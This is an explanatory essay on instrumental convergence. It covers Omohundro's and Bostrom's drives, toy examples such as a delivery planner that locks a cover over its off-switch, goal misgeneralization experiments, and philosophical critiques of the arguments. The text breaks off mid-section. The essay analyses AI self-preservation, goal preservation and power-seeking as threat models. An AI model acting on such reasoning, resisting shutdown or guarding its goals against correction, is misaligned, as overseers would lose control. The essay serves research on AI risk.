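# Instrumental convergence in goal-directed systems beyond large language models

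## The claim and the concepts behind it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means. A final goal is an outcome a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps to reach another. A chess-playing machine and a paperclip-making machine have unrelated purposes, yet each does better if it stays in operation and has plenty of energy and computing power. The thesis is about goal-directed systems, meaning systems whose pursuit of some outcome explains their behaviour well, whether or not they use language. Its proponents apply it to planning programs and programs that learn by trial and error, as well as to animals and companies. Much of the disagreement is about what a system has to be like for the thesis to hold.

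### Omohundro and Bostrom

The modern form of the idea comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He gave an early version in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), with four "natural drives": efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives*, the better-known statement, went online in November 2007 and appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, a decade before large language models. It is about "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design".

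Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, shows most plainly how broad the claim is. It defines an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to bring it about. "I don't care what the goal is," Omohundro told the audience, and he said it also made no difference whether the system was built with neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. His running example was a robot whose only goal was to play good chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later summarized the argument by saying that if your goal is good chess, and a switched-off robot plays none, "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off".

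The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave the definition that later writers usually quote. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls certain instrumental values convergent because "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many different situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The paper uses the thesis to show that an observer can partly predict an unfamiliar agent's behavior by guessing at its means, even without knowing its final goal. Such prediction might otherwise seem impossible, because Bostrom also argues that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

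The two lists of convergent goals overlap heavily.

| What the system pursues | Omohundro | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | Self-protection | Self-preservation |
| Keeping its present final goals | Protection of the utility function from modification | Goal-content integrity |
| Choosing better | Self-modelling, self-improvement, rational economic behaviour | Cognitive enhancement |
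| Getting more out of what it has | Efficient use of resources | Technological perfection |
| Having more to work with | Resource acquisition | Resource acquisition |
| Keeping its measure of success accurate | Protection of utility measurement from corruption | (not a separate item) |

Omohundro's word "drive" has caused some confusion. In *The Basic AI Drives*, it means only a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests the kind of inner urge people feel. He gives the example of filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for humans even though nobody has a drive to do it.

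Neither list includes power, roughly the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, though it dominates the later literature. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that the idea plays little explicit part in either paper, but that many if not all of the proposed goals are ways of having or getting power. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) argues that researchers have studied how instrumental goals emerge and how to curb them, but have largely not examined what kind of thing these goals are.

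### A robot in a corridor

A small example can introduce most of the technical vocabulary. A robot starts on square 4 of a five-square corridor, with a key on square 1, a locked chest on square 3 and a coin on square 5. Each move takes it one square left or right. It picks up the key by stepping on it, and the chest opens if the robot arrives with the key. The episode ends when the robot opens the chest or takes the coin.

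The *state* is everything that affects what happens next. In this example, it consists of the robot's square and whether the robot has the key. The key must be included because stepping onto square 3 opens the chest only if the robot has it. The next state then depends only on the current state and the move, which makes the corridor a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of choice over time in reinforcement learning research. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the robot does in each state. "Go left until you have the key, then go right" is a policy, and so is "always go right".

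A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action. Suppose opening the chest earns 1, taking the coin earns 0.2 and everything else earns nothing. The *discount rate*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives after n moves is multiplied by γⁿ. The chest takes five moves (three left, past the chest to the key, then two back) and the coin takes one. At γ = 0.9, the chest is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, at the start and the coin 0.18, so the best policy fetches the key. At γ = 0.5, the figures are about 0.03 and 0.10, so the best policy takes the coin. The switch comes near γ = 0.67. Whether the key is worth fetching can therefore depend on how much later rewards count, even when the rewards themselves stay the same.

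A *utility function* is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents an agent's own preferences. People often confuse it with the similar reward function, which gives the numbers a training procedure assigns as the agent acts. Suppose now that there is no discounting, that the lock is rusty, and that a failed try ends the episode. If the key works with probability 0.7, and the agent's utilities are 1 for the open chest, 0.2 for the coin and 0 for neither, then going for the key has an expected utility of 0.7, compared with 0.2 for the coin. An *expected utility maximiser* always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted utility, so it goes for the key. It would give up on the chest only if the chance of success fell below one in five. Tarsney stresses that this is an assumption about how an agent connects means to ends, and that it leaves the ends open. The agent can have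 any ranking of outcomes, including one that puts the coin first.

For a robot whose final goal is an open chest, having the key is an instrumental goal. If the same key also opens a second chest, a robot has a reason to fetch it whichever chest it aims to open, though a robot that aims to get the coin does not. This is a small example of instrumental convergence. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, states the general thesis in similar terms. If all policies are divided into two groups by some simple feature, such as whether they fetch the key, and the best policies for most goals fall into the same group, that group is a convergent strategy. The thesis covers most goals, so it allows exceptions. Someone who treasures a particular oak will not fell it for timber, and according to Arbital it is irrelevant that most of the other goals this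 person might have had would favour felling it.

### Four systems, and where each might keep a goal

Four kinds of system recur in arguments about the thesis, and they differ in where one would look for the goal.

A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a set point and switches the heating on or off. If it has a goal, that goal is to keep the room at the set point. But it has no model of the future or of itself, and its only possible action is to flip a switch. One can describe it as pursuing 20 degrees, or just as a switch with a sensor attached. Nobody expects it to resist being taken off the wall, so anyone who counts thermostats as goal-directed has to explain why instrumental convergence doesn't apply to them.

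A planner is a program that searches a model of its actions and their effects for a sequence that reaches a stated goal. The goal is an explicit list of conditions that an engineer can read and edit. Given the corridor and the single condition "chest open", a planner returns left, left, left, right, right. Getting the key is a step in this plan, although nobody put it on the list. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes an idealised version of such a program, an agent that chooses, out of all the strategies its resources allow, the one that leads to the final state with the highest utility. The agent's utility function is separate from the rules for how the world changes, so it is clear where the goal is. The plans a planner can find still depend on its model, so if the model of the corridor contains no off-switch, no plan will involve one.

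A reinforcement learner's goal is harder to identify. No one writes a goal into the system. Instead, training adjusts its behaviour by trial and error so that it earns more reward. This produces a policy, now usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. The goal might be the reward function, though that belongs to the training set-up and may be gone once training ends. It might also be something encoded in the network's weights, or only a pattern in what the system does.

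The last kind is the language-model agent. In the usual arrangement, as Tarsney describes it, a user states an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and surrounding software carries it out, with updates as feedback comes in. The objective is written down, much as it is for a planner, but the network that reads it has already been trained. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists the typical stages as pre-training on text, fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Developers intend some of these stages to shape the values the system acts on. The prompt and the trained dispositions are therefore both places to look for the system's goal, and they may differ.

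### Reward and learned goal

Experiments suggest that a reinforcement learner's goal can differ from its reward function. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. Agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still competently reached the far end but generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned identical rewards throughout training, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

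Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward the designers had in mind, from the behavioural objective, which is the one the agent appears to optimise. Researchers always have to infer an agent's behavioural objective from its behaviour. For example, running to the right and running towards a tall wall look the same in most levels, so it took further tests to favour "move right".

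Another of their experiments, Keys and Chests, is a larger relative of the corridor above. Agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always scarce. Test mazes reversed the proportions, and the agents routinely gathered every key before opening the remaining chests. The surplus keys earned nothing, and the delay would have lowered the discounted reward. The agents had apparently come to pursue keys regardless of their use, though an observer who saw only the hoarding might well take it for instrumental convergence, with the agents collecting keys because they lead to chests. A system can pursue a convergent means without working out what it is good for. Arbital gives the human example of curiosity, which evolved as a separate drive, so people don't have to calculate the value of each piece of information.

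The most recent reward is also an unreliable guide to what an agent will pursue. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape. Most of the agents then had a second round of training with a different object or, in some cases, the same one. Afterwards, the researchers offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. The choices were fairly orderly, although nothing in the training had required consistent preferences. A single score per object predicted which of two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for checking. Agents also kept some preference for features of the first object after a second round in which those features played no part in the goal. These are small networks in a toy world, and it is a natural guess, but only a guess, that the findings extend to language models, which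 go through many stages of training.

The gap between reward and goal also depends on the training method. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can earn near-optimal average reward while pursuing a proxy goal that fails in new surroundings. In the same formal setting, this cannot happen when training minimises the worst-case shortfall from the best achievable result. In grid-world tests, existing methods that aim to minimise this shortfall were more robust but did not always find a policy that did so.

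Applying the thesis to a system raises two questions. The first is whether the system has goals in the relevant sense, which neither its reward function nor a convenient description can settle. The second is whether having goals is enough to make it pursue the means the thesis describes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two claims in Bostrom's definition. One is that certain means would raise the chances of achieving most final goals, and the other is that agents will pursue those means. Thorstad observes that many arguments from the first claim to the second assume that the agent has goals and optimises for them. Even an agent that does so usually has several goals, which can conflict. For example, money would help most people get what they want, but most would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people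 and the law.

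## The informal argument and what it asks of a system

The informal argument for instrumental convergence fits in six steps. Here it is for staying in operation, applied to a system that has one final goal and has not yet reached it:

1. Reaching the goal takes further action by the system.
2. Once someone switches the system off it cannot act, so a switch-off makes the goal less likely.
3. The system has some action available that makes a switch-off less likely.
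4. The system's model of the world covers the facts in steps 2 and 3.
5. The system chooses its actions by their expected effect on the goal.
6. The system therefore takes the protective action, unless something else would serve the goal better.

None of the steps depends on what the goal is, so the argument applies equally to chess, paperclips and parcel delivery, as long as step 1 holds. Replacing "is off" with "is short of energy" in the steps gives the argument for acquiring resources.

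Published versions usually state the first two steps and the conclusion, and leave the other steps implicit in the words "intelligent" or "rational". *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), for example, argues that in nearly all futures where a system's goal is achieved, the system is still running at the time. That doesn't quite establish step 2, which depends on whether the goal would have been achieved without the system. *The Veto Variable* (2026) is more exact. It argues that if a goal requires the system to run for some period, it follows logically that shutting the system down before the period ends makes the goal less fully achieved, so the conclusion needs no premise about what agents typically do. But not every goal meets that condition. If a robot's goal is for a clinic to get its medicine, and a faster robot is waiting to replace it, staying on would not serve the goal,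 and switching off might.

Step 6 requires a means to be better than the alternatives for most goals, not just better than doing nothing. Arbital gives the example of a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco, which is better than staying at home if you want to go there, but worse than a $400 ticket. It is easy to believe that "acquire resources" meets this requirement, but much harder to believe that "mine resources with pickaxes" does.

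It is also somewhat unclear what "serving a goal" means and how strongly it influences a system's choices. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and examines whether the existing accounts, based on probability or fit, can support it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to ask what follows if an agent's desires are drawn at random. According to the summary in *The Veto Variable*, such an agent is biased towards certain choices, including keeping its desires and leaving itself more choices later, but is not guaranteed to make them.

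### A delivery planner and an off-switch

A small planner illustrates steps 3 to 5. A robot is at a depot at 9 a.m. An engineer gives its planner one of three goals to achieve by 5 p.m.: five boxes of medicine at the clinic, five sacks of letters at the office, or five trays of food at the school. Every delivery takes an hour, including the trip back. The planner's model lists the conditions that must hold before each action can happen, and every list includes "powered on".

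The planner chains backwards from the goal to find an action that would achieve it. For "fifth box at the clinic", that action is delivering the fifth box, which requires that the box is at the depot and the robot is powered on. These conditions become subgoals, and the planner repeats the procedure until it reaches conditions that already hold. If the engineer had picked the letters or the food, the subgoals would no longer involve the boxes but would still include "powered on", even though nobody listed it as a goal.

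So far this doesn't change what the robot does. It is already on at 9 a.m., and nothing in the model turns it off, so the planner treats "powered on" as satisfied and adds no step to keep the robot on.

Now the engineer adds two facts to the model. At noon a caretaker switches the robot off for the day, if the switch is within reach. The robot can prevent this by locking a cover over the switch, which takes an hour. Only three deliveries fit in before noon, so the robot must be powered on in the afternoon to make the fourth and fifth. Working backward from that requirement, the planner finds one action that meets it, locking the cover. It returns a plan such as locking the cover and then delivering from ten until three. The plans for letters and food include the same step.

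Suppose the engineer deletes the caretaker's visit from the model, though the caretaker still comes. The planner goes back to its earlier plan, so the robot starts delivering at nine and the caretaker switches it off after the third box. The robot still needs power for every delivery, and "powered on" is still a subgoal, but the plan no longer includes the step that protects the robot's power.

Shortening the horizon has the same effect. With the visit restored, a planner that looks only as far as noon tries to deliver as many boxes as it can by then. It can deliver three if it starts right away but only two if it locks the cover first, so it leaves the cover open.

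A planner with a fairly short horizon can still protect itself, provided that the threat falls within that horizon while there is time to act. Suppose the planner makes a new plan every hour, looking three hours ahead each time. At nine it delivers, for the reason just given. At ten, delivering and locking the cover are equally good. At eleven its window reaches 2 p.m., and it can either make one more delivery before the caretaker comes or lock the cover and make two afterwards, so it locks the cover if it hasn't already. With a one-hour window it would never do so, because a delivery in the next hour always beats an hour spent on the lock.

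### Five features

Each part of the argument relies on some feature of the system, and removing the feature changes what the robot does.

| Feature | What the argument uses it for | The robot without it |
|---|---|---|
| A model of consequences | Linking a switch-off to later failure | It follows a fixed timetable until the caretaker arrives |
| Choice of actions by their consequences | Getting from "this would help" to doing it | The planner prints a plan that includes the lock, but the robot runs an old routine |
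| A model that includes the system itself | Representing its own operation as something that can end | The planner runs on an office server and steers the robot by radio. It protects the robot's switch and ignores the server's |
| A long enough horizon | Counting the losses that follow a switch-off | Its plans stop at noon, and the cover stays open |
| Actions that affect the means | Having something to do about the threat | There is no cover to lock, and the planner finds no way to deliver five boxes |

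The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out similar conditions in his work on AI risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) limits its argument to systems that do "agentic planning", which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives. His later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* distinguishes the ability to plan from behaviour that planning actually drives. A system may be able to plan and still act from habit on a particular occasion, as the robot with the old routine does. The essay adds conditions on the system's motivations and incentives because it is about systems that might try to take over. A robot can lock a cover without meeting those further conditions.

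Choosing by consequences is a strong condition because it means the system gives no weight to the act itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural responses to the theorem deny this assumption. An agent that objects to tampering itself could see that locking the cover would get more boxes delivered and still leave it open.

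A chess engine has several of the features but still fails the test. It searches deeply through the consequences of its moves and picks the best line it finds. But its model contains only board positions, and its only actions are legal moves, so no amount of search will find a way to keep the computer plugged in. Omohundro's chess robot was different because its model included the room it stood in. Within the game, an ordinary engine does show something like convergence, since it usually protects its pieces. Arbital warns against reading this as a drive to protect pawns, because the engine will give up a pawn whenever that makes checkmate more likely. Similarly, people buy plane tickets in order to fly, without needing a separate urge to buy tickets.

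A system can show the behaviour without having all five features that the argument requires. Arbital says that a system won't automatically treat "get more computing power" as useful unless it understands that it is a program and does better with more resources. It adds that if programmers give a system more computing power and its results improve, training could reinforce whatever the system did to bring that about. The system would end up seeking computing power without any model of why it helps.

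For a reinforcement learner, the argument depends on what happened in training rather than on what the system can work out. The delivery planner can lock the cover on its first day because the plan follows from its model. A learner with no such model has to try the lock by chance, probably many times, and earn more reward on the days it does. If nobody switched it off in training, it has no relevant experience to learn from. It might still carry over some habit that happens to keep it running, but the six-step argument gives no reason to expect one.

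### When the goals on the list compete

Up to now the robot has had one goal at a time. Suppose the engineer adds a requirement that the switch be within the caretaker's reach at noon. If the planner has to satisfy every requirement, there is no plan for five boxes. If it instead adds up points, with 1 for each box and w for leaving the switch within reach, locking the cover earns 5 and leaving it open earns 3 + w, so the robot locks the cover only if w is below 2.

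Whether the robot locks the cover also depends on how many boxes it has to deliver. If ten are due by 5 p.m., it delivers seven with the cover locked and three with it open, so it locks the cover whenever w is below 4. A value of w that keeps the switch within reach when there are few boxes may therefore be too low when there are many.

Whatever the value of w, staying on would help with the deliveries. Whether the robot tries to stay on is another matter, and Thorstad argues that a good deal of writing on AI risk runs the two together. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* names the two claims in Bostrom's definition and adds a third:

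- Goal Realization: certain means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

The bank-robbery example shows how much these claims differ. Most people pursue money to some extent, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. That is partly because the attempt would fail, but Thorstad adds that most people also find the prospect rather unappealing.

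Thorstad's shutdown paper applies the point to self-preservation. The usual premise is that, for a wide range of final goals, an agent would improve its chances of achieving them by preserving itself. To predict what an agent with several goals will do, the premise has to cover whole sets of goals and include a rule for trading them off. The robot's rule was a sum of points, and the result depended on w. Without some assumption about which goals are in the set and how they are weighted, we can't infer whether the agent will resist being switched off. The argument needs a further assumption when the agent's own actions would lead to a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would set back many final goals. It has to assume either that the agent puts no final value on things like human welfare or that its other goals can outweigh them.

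Defenders of the argument often reply that AI systems will probably be misaligned, meaning that their goals will differ from what people want. Thorstad accepts that this will happen to some degree but thinks the reply works only if the misalignment is of a particular sort. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for worry. One dangerous sort is *catastrophic underweighting*, in which the system counts human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. Another is *rapid swamping*, in which the system values something so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm of disempowerment. In the depot, the engineer can underweight the caretaker's access by setting w too low, and deliveries will swamp any fixed w if each box is worth enough points.

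Thorstad doubts that misalignment on this scale is likely in advanced systems, partly because language models understand what people object to. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and it answered that it would not, on moral grounds. This is fairly weak evidence, since a system can give the right answer about an action without following that answer when it acts. It also offers no reassurance about planners like the one in the depot. Such a planner takes into account only the items on its list, so w is zero if the engineer forgets to include the caretaker.

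Competition between goals thus weakens the argument most for systems with rich goals and hardly at all for systems with one narrow goal. But a system with one narrow goal often has a narrow model of the world too, as the chess engine does, and then the argument fails because of the model. The worrying case is a system that has a broad model of the world but whose goals leave out most of what people care about.

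Tarsney argues that convergence is more likely to predict what artificial agents do if they have chances to gain absolute or near-absolute power. Most people never get such a chance, so their restraint is limited evidence of how agents that do get one would behave.

### Plans or agents?

All five features belong to the system, but some writers on AI risk think instrumental convergence has a different source. Zack Davis has argued that it is a fact about reality, specifically the space of possible plans, and has nothing to do with an AI's psychology. Rob Bensinger gave a fuller version of the argument in 2023. He considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, knowing only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technology, such as fast whole-brain emulation. Bensinger thinks that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.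 On this view, the danger comes from the task, and the sort of mind that drew up the plan makes little difference.

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on where instrumental convergence comes from, replies that this differs from Bostrom's claim. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most *goals* favour similar actions, while Bensinger's claim is that most *plans* that succeed at a hard goal are dangerous. Turner calls the second claim success-conditioned convergence. One can accept either claim without the other, since a single goal might have mostly dangerous solutions even if other goals had safe ones.

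Turner's main objection is that both claims need an assumption about how the system chooses. "Most plans" has no meaning until someone says how likely each plan is. Weighting plans by length is one way to do that, but it assumes something about how AI systems generate and choose plans. A system that is averse to lying will choose a different plan from one that hates people, even if both face the same world and task.

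The depot example partly supports both sides. With the caretaker's visit in the model, every plan that delivers five boxes includes locking the cover before noon, so it makes no difference how one draws from the successful plans. This supports Davis and Bensinger, because it is a fact about the depot and would be true whoever did the planning. Turner allows for such cases, and says that when there is no safe way to succeed, the danger lies in trying to succeed at all. Even then, a planner willing to settle for three boxes could leave the cover alone.

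The robot could also have the option of asking the caretaker to leave it on, which takes an hour and works four times in five. A refusal is final. If the planner maximizes only the chance of delivering five boxes, it will choose a plan that allows for locking the cover, because such a plan is certain to succeed. If it rules out the lock, its chance of success is at most 0.8. Turner calls the difference the *alignment tax*, the chance of success that a system gives up by keeping to safe plans. The robot's environment determines the size of the tax, 0.2 in this case, but whether the robot gives up that chance depends on how its planner chooses plans.

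Turner therefore seems to be right about the logic. But Bensinger's version brings out a kind of system that the five features make easy to overlook. Someone could ask a program for a plan, read it, and carry it out by hand. The program might have no model of itself and only print text, yet the plan could still include disabling the off-switch of whatever machine was to execute it. The danger then depends on how hard the program searches for a plan that will succeed and whether anything screens out the dangerous ones.

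Turner allows for the weaker conjecture that optimising hard for success will by default produce systems that pick dangerous plans, largely because so many successful plans are dangerous. This looks more promising than the original claim, but it concerns what certain methods of building AI tend to produce. Counting plans can't establish that without evidence from systems built with those methods.

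### Does a rational agent keep its goals?

Omohundro and Bostrom both include goal preservation on their lists, and the argument for it closely resembles the argument for staying in operation. *Institutional AI* (2026) paraphrases Bostrom's reason, which is that agents are more likely to act in future to achieve their present goals if they still have those goals then. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the version for an agent that maximises a utility function. Such an agent will never choose an action that it predicts will alter that function, because afterwards it would no longer be maximising the same thing.

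Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Proponents of instrumental convergence can rely only on means-rationality, because they usually also hold that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. On their account, means-rationality requires an agent to take the means only to goals it has, so an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has to take the means to it.

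One example from Southan, Ward and Semler, slightly simplified by a critic, concerns Marian, whose goal is to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days. Unless Marian presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, the goal will be gone by the second, and the wall will stay unfinished. Marian knows this and doesn't press the button. Marian paints on the first day but not on the second, when the goal is gone. In their view, Marian never fails to take a required means to a goal Marian has at the time.

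The obvious objection is that Marian went wrong on the first day, by letting the goal lapse. The paper calls this the "delay objection". It accepts that it is normally irrational to set oneself up to lack the means one will need later, but claims that "this is not true when the means in question is the goal itself". While the agent still has the goal, it can't fail to achieve it as a result of having abandoned it, and by the time the failure comes, it no longer has the goal.

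The best reply comes from the critic who simplified the example in an online discussion of the paper, and it is that this is the wrong kind of failure to look for. An agent is means-irrational when it fails to take a necessary means to its goal, which can happen well before the goal goes unachieved. When Marian decides not to press the button, Marian still wants the wall to be blue and can see that it won't be without the button. Keeping the goal is a necessary means to painting the wall, so the decision is irrational when Marian makes it.

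This reply seems right about Marian, but it assumes that an agent judges the future by its current goal. Other participants in the discussion showed how much the argument depends on that assumption. Suppose a machine can make ten paperclips a day for ten days. On the first day it can also change its goal to baking cakes, without using any time or resources, and from then on it will only bake. It might score this choice in at least three ways.

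- If it scores all ten days by its present goal, keeping the goal is worth 100 paperclips and changing it is worth 10. It keeps the goal.
- If it scores only the first day, both options are worth 10, and it has no reason to prefer either.
- If it scores each day by whatever goal it will have on that day, it has a reason to change to the easiest goal it can find.

The first agent maximises the expected value of Σ V₀(sₜ), where V₀ is the present goal's scoring of a state and sₜ is the state at time t, so it protects its goal. The last agent maximises the expected value of Σ Vₜ(sₜ), where Vₜ is the scoring by the goal it has at time t, so it would readily exchange its goal for another. In a formal paper that the participants also discuss, Tom Everitt and colleagues similarly conclude that an agent will resist a change of goal if it evaluates the future by its current one.

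Southan denies that the paper assumes an agent that is short-sighted or that scores the future by its later goals, and replies that the argument doesn't predict what agents will do. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually rational, and claims only that dropping a goal is not *irrational*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* draws a related distinction between what an agent has reason to do and what it would be rationally coherent for it to do, and expects the two to differ at least sometimes.

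A system that judges the whole future by its present goal will tend to protect that goal, whether or not philosophers would call it irrational to do otherwise. Southan finds it plausible that AI systems will judge the future this way, but points out that this is an extra assumption. Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a thesis that would hold even for a superintelligence very different from any present AI, and such a system might have goals of some other kind.

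Goal preservation therefore requires two things that staying in operation does not. The system must still score outcomes by its present goal, even in futures where it would no longer have that goal, and its model must include the possibility that the goal changes. The delivery planner meets the first condition but not the second, because its goal list sits in a file that its model does not include. At ten o'clock, when the cover is already locked against the caretaker, the engineer can still open the file and replace the medicine with letters, and none of the robot's plans will prevent it.

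## When behaviour counts as pursuing a goal

The delivery planner's goal is stored in a file that anyone can open. A mouse or a trained network has no such file, so an observer has to judge from its behaviour whether it is pursuing a goal. Testing whether the behaviour maximises some utility function does not help, because every system passes that test.

### Everything maximises something

The corridor robot with the policy "always go right" starts on square 4, one step from the coin. If its utility function awards a point for every move to the right, the policy is not quite optimal, because the robot could step left and then right twice, earning two points instead of one before the coin ends the episode. The policy becomes optimal if the robot earns no more points after first departing from it, because a robot that steps left first then earns nothing.

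Any history of behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, because the function could rank that history highest. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits this point to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. For example, a robot that twitches at random maximises the function that ranks its actual series of twitches above every other series, and a stone maximises the utility of lying still. The fact that a system maximises some utility function therefore gives no reason to expect it to guard its off-switch.

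The recipe only works if the utility function can score the robot's own actions. Suppose instead that it can score only whether the episode ends with the chest open, with the coin, or with neither, and that there is no discounting. Now take a robot that opens the chest when it starts on square 2 but takes the coin when it starts on square 4. It could have reached either prize from either square, so no ranking that puts one prize above the other fits its behaviour. Restricting the utility function to outcomes therefore excludes some behaviour, but it also requires an explanation of why a capable system would care about outcomes in the first place.

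### Coherence arguments

For years, many writers on AI risk thought coherence arguments provided the explanation. Suppose an agent prefers a hat to a scarf, a scarf to gloves, and gloves to a hat, and will pay a penny for any swap it prefers. If it starts with the hat, a trader can offer it the gloves for the hat and a penny, then the scarf for the gloves and a penny, then the hat for the scarf and a penny. The agent ends up with its original hat and three fewer pennies, and the trader can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

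An agent follows a *dominated strategy* when another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) sets out an argument that people base on such cases. The first premise is that certain theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced systems will not pursue dominated strategies. It follows that such systems can be represented as expected utility maximisers, and writers typically then infer that they will seek resources and resist being shut down. Thornley traces the claim to Omohundro's 2007 paper.

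Thornley's objection is that no such theorems exist. The one that people cite most often, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences between gambles. One can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
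- Independence: mixing the same third gamble into two options, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.
- Continuity: roughly, no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.

The theorem is not about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, which is also often cited, is about them, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. "Dutch book" results, which concern bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences.

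The philosopher Johan Gustafsson still defends the axioms with money pumps in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so the defence depends heavily on that axiom. Completeness is also more questionable than it looks. Someone might be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent between the two, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If the dollar makes no difference, they have a *preferential gap*, which is incompatible with completeness.

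An agent with gaps in its preferences might swap the egg for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. This is a money pump, but the agent's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that such agents should never choose an option they like strictly less than one they have already turned down. An agent that follows this rule keeps the album. If its strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices, the rule protects it from every money pump for completeness without ever making it act against a preference. Some critics think the rule looks ad hoc, and expect well-trained systems to end up with mostly coherent preferences anyway. They may be right, but no theorem establishes this prediction about training.

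In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) similarly rejects the argument that we can predict what advanced AI will do from its wish to avoid exploitation. Harris's *Summary* of the paper lists three claims the argument needs: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley's agent with the egg and the album is a counterexample to the second claim. The triviality problem undermines the third, because we can predict very little about an agent whose utility function could be anything.

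Shah's objection would apply even if the theorems existed. The agent with the hat also maximises a utility function, one that ranks the history "hat, gloves, scarf, hat" above all others, and by that standard it got what it wanted. We think it lost something because we assume that it cares about its pennies and what it ends up wearing, not about the series of trades. The money pump argument therefore depends on assuming the concern for outcomes that it was supposed to establish.

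Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah. AI Impacts makes a qualified version of the argument, in which coherence is compatible with any behaviour but may push a system that is already somewhat goal-directed to become more so. This seems plausible. An agent that cares a little about money has a reason to avoid a series of trades that loses money and leaves it where it started, while a robot that twitches at random has no such reason. Training might supply the initial push, since a procedure that scores later outcomes will give a lower score to a policy that wastes its resources. In that case, the reason to expect goals is how people train the system. Many proofs of instrumental convergence assume an agent that maximises expected utility or reward, and the coherence arguments do not show that real systems meet this assumption.

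### Does competence require goals?

*The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues from what very capable systems would be able to do. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless governments halt its development. The statement defines goal-oriented behaviour, without mentioning desires or feelings, as persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does and immediately finds another plan if one is blocked.

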